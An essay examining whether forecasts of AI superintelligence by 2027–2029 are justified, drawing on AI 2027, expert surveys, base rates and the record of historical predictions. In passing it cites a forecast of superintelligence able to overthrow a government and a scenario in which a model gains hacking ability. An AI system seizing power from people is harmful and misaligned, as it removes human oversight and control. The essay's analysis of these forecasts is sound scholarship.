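# Are forecasts of AI superintelligence within a few years justified?

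## What the forecasts say and what they assume

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, and forecasters have long disagreed about when one will. The disagreement sharpened in November 2026, when several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within a few weeks of each other, to 2027 or soon after, and some company leaders said superintelligence was close. They expect it to come from the AI models that companies already sell, with AI doing more and more of the research, and don't think anyone needs to learn more about biological brains first. Other researchers look at much the same evidence and expect slower progress or a different kind of change.

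### How companies build and measure AI models

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more probable. The network learns grammar, facts and some reasoning in the process, because predicting text well requires them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more probable.

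Developers can predict the returns to pretraining fairly well, because a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. As of February 2026, no such curve was public for reinforcement learning, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an interview with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026).

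A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same benchmark to successive models and plot the scores. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. They also report that test questions leak into training text. So forecasters like measures with no maximum score. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes.

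Extrapolating a trend means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour today. In two years it will reach 64 hours if it doubles every four months, but only 8 hours if it doubles every eight months. A modest error in the doubling time therefore produces a large error in the forecast. The method also assumes that whatever caused the trend so far will continue to do so.

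### What the dates refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but forecasters define it differently. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets the bar at 90% of knowledge-work jobs in *My AI Opinions* (2026).

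The definition of superintelligence is no more settled. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as AI that is "much better than the best humans." Patel (2026) sets a lower bar in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, requiring only that AI be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher speaking at a summit held by the broadcaster NDTV, called today's models already superintelligent "in many ways" in mathematics, but noted that they still fall short on common sense. Excellence in one field does not meet any of the general definitions.

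Because these terms are vague, the AI Futures Project also dates narrower milestones, two of which it defines by what a company would choose to do. An Automated Coder is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. These milestones are far apart, so a forecast of "2027" means little unless it names the milestone. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at building AI, whereas Top-Expert-Dominating AI must also beat the best lawyers and physicians, and superintelligence, as the group defines it, must beat everyone by a large margin.

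Forecasts can also date events other than the arrival of a capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several that people confuse, including the first large effect in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The choice of event can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

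Better definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Medians, modes and probabilities

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all possible dates, including "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be far from the median.

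Alexander's forecast for AGI shows how the most likely year can come long before the median. He gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his median is 2034. The first 25% falls within about two years, or more than 10% a year. The next 25% covers seven years, at under 4% a year, and the 25% after that covers eleven years, at little more than 2% a year. If the probability is spread smoothly within each period, his most likely year is 2026 or 2027.

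Readers who mistake a forecaster's most likely year for their median will think the forecaster is much more confident than they are. The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was easy to misread in this way. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 when the scenario was published, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

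### Who says what in late 2026

The AI Futures Project published its newest forecast on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Eli Lifland's own median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The largest reason was an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

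Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave his view that month in a series of lectures and an interview. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarizes the interview. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then debated the odds of a single event in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The table compares their figures with others from 2026.

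| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | "likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 18 | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano, as Zvi reports | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |
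| Turner, as NDTV reports | 2026 | Superintelligence in 12 to 18 months | "could be", no figure |
| Kokotajlo, in conversation with Patel | November 27 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil, in conversation with Patel | November 27 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | 10–20% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | expects it, no figure |

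Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that there was a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, though he expected it within a few years, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

Some of the most alarming statements are hardly forecasts. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "superintelligence is arriving", and described AI that would vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. His post, reported by Common Dreams, gave no date or probability for this. Turner's "could be" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. This describes a simple reading of the figures, which is a weaker claim than giving her own odds. Mother Jones, which quoted her,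 judged that the consensus even among people who worry most about AI is that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

These forecasts are also not independent of each other. Lifland and colleagues say the METR assessment influenced them most, Patel cites it near the top of his essay, and Cotra works for the organization that produced it. If that assessment turned out to be badly wrong, several of the shorter timelines would lengthen.

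Most of the short forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's 1 in 3 applies only if nobody slows down. They all want the industry to slow down. If there were a one-in-four chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, Christiano's 1 in 3 would fall to an unconditional 1 in 4.

On the other side, Erdil forecasts a later date for the same event, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree about more than the date. They call advanced AI transformative, but hold that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. Arvind Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the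 effects to take decades. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that this way of thinking about AI holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, breaks it.

Narayanan and the AI Futures Project could, in principle, both be right about 2027, because AI able to do all white-collar work might exist inside one company while work in other offices changes little. Alexander gives a 50% chance that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

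### Four assumptions behind a short forecast

Superintelligence will arrive within one to three years only if current trends continue. Lifland and colleagues used simple curves to extend several of these trends, including how much researchers say AI multiplies their work and the share of research tasks that AI carries out at Anthropic. The curves reach a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The recent pace of progress has come with rapid growth in investment and computing power, and Alexander thinks a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects.

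The forecasts also assume that the trends measure general ability. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both favor tasks that a computer can check, so scores could rise faster than ability at work that nobody can check quickly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they already have, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark trends imply. Amodei accepts that the need for checkable answers is a reason for doubt, but he sees plenty of cases where models apply skills to tasks outside their training.

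Short forecasts also assume that AI isn't missing an essential ingredient that only brains are known to have. People learn from few examples and keep learning on the job. Patel (2026) defends his forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* but concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities of this kind and are less productive as a result. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, Shapira's guest in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, has built a research program around "brain-like" AGI and expects a shift away from today's kind of model. Kokotajlo replies to such worries that the weaknesses will disappear once AI is doing the research.

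That reply depends on the remaining assumption, that AI will speed up AI research enough to cover whatever distance is left. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Erdil describes a loop in which better AIs use a fixed pool of computing power more efficiently, which yields still better AIs, and so on for many rounds before the loop stops. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that it would last that many rounds.

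Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI may require data from fields outside AI research, and that METR's assessment of Anthropic does not test that step. This seems right, so someone could accept everything Lifland and colleagues expect of AI research in 2027 and still doubt their figure, in the table above, for white-collar work in general.

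The four assumptions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading. For example, fast enough research might supply a missing ingredient, and misleading test scores would also undermine the measured speed-up. Still, a forecast cannot be more probable than the least probable assumption it requires.

### What "justified" means

A forecast is justified when its stated confidence fits the evidence, whether or not it comes true. Christiano's forecast is 1 in 3, and a skeptic might say 1 in 100. If a year passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, an observer who began by trusting the two equally should favor the skeptic by only about 60 to 40, because the skeptic gave that outcome 99% and Christiano gave it 67%. If superintelligence did arrive, the same observer should favor Christiano by about 97 to 3.

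A single outcome can be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Zvi, in *AI #194*, gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, in which Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while other forecasters put Hillary Clinton at 99%. Had Clinton won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credit. The usual remedy is to score forecasters over many predictions and check whether the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Most AGI forecasts have not yet come due, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

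## How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of human-level AI were wrong by decades, and skeptics often cite them as a reason to distrust current ones. In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts and found that some of the famous predictions, though still wrong, were more cautious in context than when quoted.

### Predictions from 1957 to 2001

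| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Failed (it took forty) |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" appears "within the twentieth century" | Failed |
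| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | Failed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | No superhuman intelligence by 2023 |
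| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Unresolved |
| Shane Legg, 2001 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Unresolved |

Writers usually date Simon's line about "any work" to 1965, but that was the year he reprinted it in a book. In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and some face-to-face services, so he may not have meant a human-level mind. Minsky's line comes from an article in *Life* by Brad Darrach, and Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" in the article, and a researcher he interviewed said many of its quotations were imaginary. Nobody disputes that the 1967 sentence is authentic, and that prediction failed just as clearly.

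The British mathematician I. J. Good is the closest predecessor to today's forecasters. He predicted a machine far beyond any human at every intellectual activity, and he expected it to design still better machines in what he called an "explosion". In 1959 he guessed this machine would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1970 he said 1994, give or take ten years. His 1965 forecast said only "more probable than not", so that miss alone should count little against him, but all his other dates passed without such a machine too.

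Some computer scientists were less optimistic even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 42% said machines would take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence, and they have been right so far. According to Muehlhauser, the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. A later search found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

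Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and worked out when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record. That seems generous, because Moravec's first date was wrong, he moved it to 2040, and the other two dates have not arrived. Those dates look good mainly because they agree with what many forecasters expect now. Kurzweil did make a checkable prediction, that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", though a machine could pass for human in a text conversation and still be far from superintelligent. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left.

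### The collection of 95 predictions

The best-known study of a large set of such forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two other researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

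Experts' dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Many forecasts nonetheless clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. That is soon enough to make the work seem important, but late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to the date. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not make these dates any more accurate.

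In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reanalyzed the data and found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date as if it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, and they agreed that this was a mistake. AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if optimists choose that field.

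The failed forecasts are weak evidence too. A forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date before 2012, so the failed forecasts were bound to have short time horizons. There are also only fifteen of them. The sample was narrow as well. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted, 46 came from early AI scientists, one circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

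People become good at judgments when they make them repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback, which is a reason to expect their forecasts to be unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala add that people predict "grind", meaning steady work with known methods, much better than insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to being proved because it had been open for so long. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Because grind is easier to predict, a short forecast is more believable if there is evidence that only grind is left, and the one-to-three-year forecasts do depend on something like that. The old complaint that forecasters choose conveniently distant dates doesn't apply to these forecasts, since the people making them will still be around when the dates pass.

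### What seventy years of failure imply

Researchers have pursued human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and have not succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession gives a forecast from this record alone. It starts with every yearly chance of success from 0 to 1 equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that fit the failures so far. After *n* years of failure, the chance of *m* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). By 2026 *n* is 70, so the chance of success within three years is 1 − 71/74, or about 4%. The chance rises to about 12% within ten years and 50% by 2097.

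The rule gives silly answers for early years. In 1956 it would have given a 75% chance of success by 1959. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and estimated a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. After 70 years without success, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 370, and the chance over three years is 0.8%.

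Davidson also changed what counts as an attempt, which raises the estimate. In 1960 only a handful of people did AI research, on very slow machines, yet Laplace's rule gives that year the same weight as 2026. Some of Davidson's versions count growth in research effort or computing power instead of years. Combining his versions, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

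The result of this argument depends most on what counts as one attempt, and nobody knows the right choice. If the next three years see as much research effort as all the years since 1956, and every unit of effort is a separate attempt, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 50%. But returns to research usually diminish, so perhaps each doubling of total effort should count as one attempt. If the total has doubled 20 times without success, the chance of success in the next doubling is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, about the same as the estimate from counting calendar years.

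Four percent is still a fair starting point for someone who has seen no other evidence, so a short forecast needs evidence strong enough to raise it. For a single year, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 72. Raising that to Christiano's 1 in 3 takes evidence about 35 times as probable if success is a year away as if it is not. Three independent findings, each a little over three times as probable on the same comparison, would be enough. But much of the recent evidence is not independent, and superintelligence is harder to achieve than the human-level AI in the calculation.

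### Forecasts that came in too low

Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon as saying in 1963 that prophecies about technology are usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially. Some recent short-range forecasts have been much too conservative.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction company Hypermind. Its forecasters, who had money at stake, predicted the best AI score on several benchmarks by June of each year. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. They were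 too optimistic about a test in which researchers alter images to fool the model, expecting 70.4% when the actual score was 66.6%.

Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", according to the AI Futures Project. He moved his median forecast for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050, a change that looks small given what he has published since.

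Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, told a story of how AI would develop each year up to 2026. He predicted that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model by 2023, which was about right, and many people now read the essay as a description of the boom that followed ChatGPT. Some progress came sooner than he predicted. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He expected AI to make propaganda far more powerful than it has so far. By his own account, he relied almost entirely on intuition. The essay is impressive, but people remember it because it turned out well and have forgotten plenty of essays from 2021 that did not.

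Errors also depend on the kind of task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI wrote simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. Forecasters also expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by 2021, but robots still could not do so by then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters on the whole overestimated benchmark scores for 2025, so their bias toward caution is not permanent. No single correction therefore works for every forecast, and shortening them all because progress on MATH was faster than expected would have made the 2025 forecasts worse.

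### AI 2027

AI 2027 is the most closely tracked forecast in the field. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with Scott Alexander and published it in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI makes its software research 50% faster in early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. By the end of 2027, the company has superintelligence.

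The AI 2027 team began drafting in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they kept the 2027 date because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have required a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

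Then the dates moved, first later and then earlier. The milestones change along the way, so only figures for the same milestone are comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
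| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

On December 30, 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. With Lifland's settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. The new one gave December 2031. Only about one of those five years came from new estimates of quantities such as the growth of time horizons. About two came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. The rest came from expecting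 slower growth in computing power and staff, and from including the computing power that experiments need.

Newspapers reported in January that the authors now expected an AI apocalypse later than they had forecast. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays the Guardian's coverage, in which Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many other people had also pushed their dates back during 2025 as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was.

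On February 12, 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half speed, and the overall score was about 0.65. At that rate, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

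The average combines very different results. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if compared with the path the authors' model implied, or 0.66 times if compared with the path they had drawn by mistake.

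The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the weakest result was the speed-up AI gave to research, which the authors themselves estimated at only 17% of what they had predicted. The respectable average came mostly from benchmark scores and data centers. This is a good objection because the whole story depends on that speed-up. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that the systems are useful, but it doesn't measure their effect on research.

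The grade rose anyway. A July note put the pace at 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the increase may be an artifact, since the August update dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in so low. In a clear miss, the scenario had the Chinese state merging the country's AI projects and putting large resources into computing power by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this.

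The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious dates to the original project, was more struck by the accuracy of the plot. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that AI 2027 described a model that became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and a company that kept its best model from the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview matched both in April 2026. FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many details of a story came true, and striking matches are easier to remember than misses.

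In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had assumed before. He had also required an Automated Coder to handle tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that cut alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

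The August revision was smaller. It added two methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The authors conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose the inputs.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on the measure that had been furthest behind. They admitted that even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had a probability of less than 4%. They looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. They still moved their dates to 2027, using methods that belong with the other models of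 AI accelerating its own development.

### Responsiveness or instability

The kinder reading is that these forecasters change their minds when the facts change. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. At the time he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The trends sped up and he shortened his dates as promised, so he deserves more trust than a forecaster who had stuck to 2030 despite the new evidence.

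The changes also look smaller given how uncertain the forecasters said they were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance that it would arrive by January 2030, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His median could move by three years and still be a date he had already considered possible.

The way some forecasters revised their dates is a worse sign. If a forecaster takes in evidence promptly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2070 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027. It moved later at each change in 2025, and his dates have moved earlier at each revision since April 2026. Runs like these suggest that he reacts too slowly to each trend and then has to catch up, although a few long-lasting causes could produce them too.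 Some revisions had little to do with evidence about AI. Lifland can't fully remember why he shortened his median to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

The December 2025 revision is the most worrying, because most of it came from fixing mistakes and omissions in the old model. If fixing them can move the forecast by up to five years, the method's error is larger than the one-to-three-year window in dispute. The under-4% surprise also suggests that the model was badly wrong, although METR's estimate may instead be too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. Revisions this large make it hard to trust any particular year, including 2027. They are much less of a problem for the claim, which the forecasters have made throughout, that a date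 within a few years has a substantial probability.

FutureSearch saw much of the same evidence as Kokotajlo and Lifland but changed its forecast less. In April 2026 it moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031, while they moved theirs by a year and a half or more.

In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he thought unknown mistakes in the model probably made its date too early. In August 2026 he wrote that the later date still looked more accurate. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as he expected by November, then the model's date was already too late and his adjustment increased the error.

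## Surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments

AI 2027 comes from people who know each other and read each other's work. Surveys reach far more people, most of whom have no published forecast to defend. Repeating a survey also shows how opinion is changing.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyzes the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a given probability, such as 50%, of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

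Changing the definition moved the median forecast much further. AI Impacts asked some participants when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The median answer was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later.

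Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to deployment, but the definition covers machines that "could be built", whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps people picture a specific job, such as surgeon or plumber, when they read "occupation", but nothing as specific when they read "task". Anyone who quotes only 2047 has picked one of two incompatible answers. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the two answers and showing how widely individual researchers disagree.

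The medians also don't show how much probability respondents gave to earlier dates. For the version of the question about tasks, Grace and colleagues reported an estimated 10% chance by 2027, provided that science continued without disruption. The respondents therefore did not rule out short forecasts, although skeptics cite the survey against them.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the median forecast for all tasks in each round: 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median for all occupations in 2024 was 2098, still 56 years later than the median for all tasks.

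The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, and about 70% of the drop came after 2022. Part of the drop may reflect a change in who answered, since AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. The direction is still clear enough, because the expected date moved earlier again in 2024, when the number of venues stayed the same.

The newest of these answers are now two years old. Portfolio reports that they come from about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited (2,052 of 19,874). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

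The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods rather than dates in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is good evidence that most doubted scaling alone would be enough, but weaker evidence about timing, because a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect a new method within a few years. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research also expect it to find new methods.

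### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a three-year panel in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the launch report, describes a plan to survey computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

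In its first surveys, the institute asked panelists about a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that comes close to superintelligence, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. The experts' answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance they gave the scenario. The figure is not that probability, because a panelist who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of colleagues to disagree, would also have answered 23%. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

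In its eighth survey, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but no figure for the public.

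Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). The conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2058. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Only a small part of that 20% can fall in the next three years, and superintelligence requires more than AGI. However, a superintelligent system that a company kept to itself would not count as AGI under this definition.

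Some of the experts' other answers are hard to reconcile. They forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, on the scale METR uses for its time horizons. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect 8 hours until 2030, which implies that each later doubling would take more than two years. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028 and the public in 2037. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

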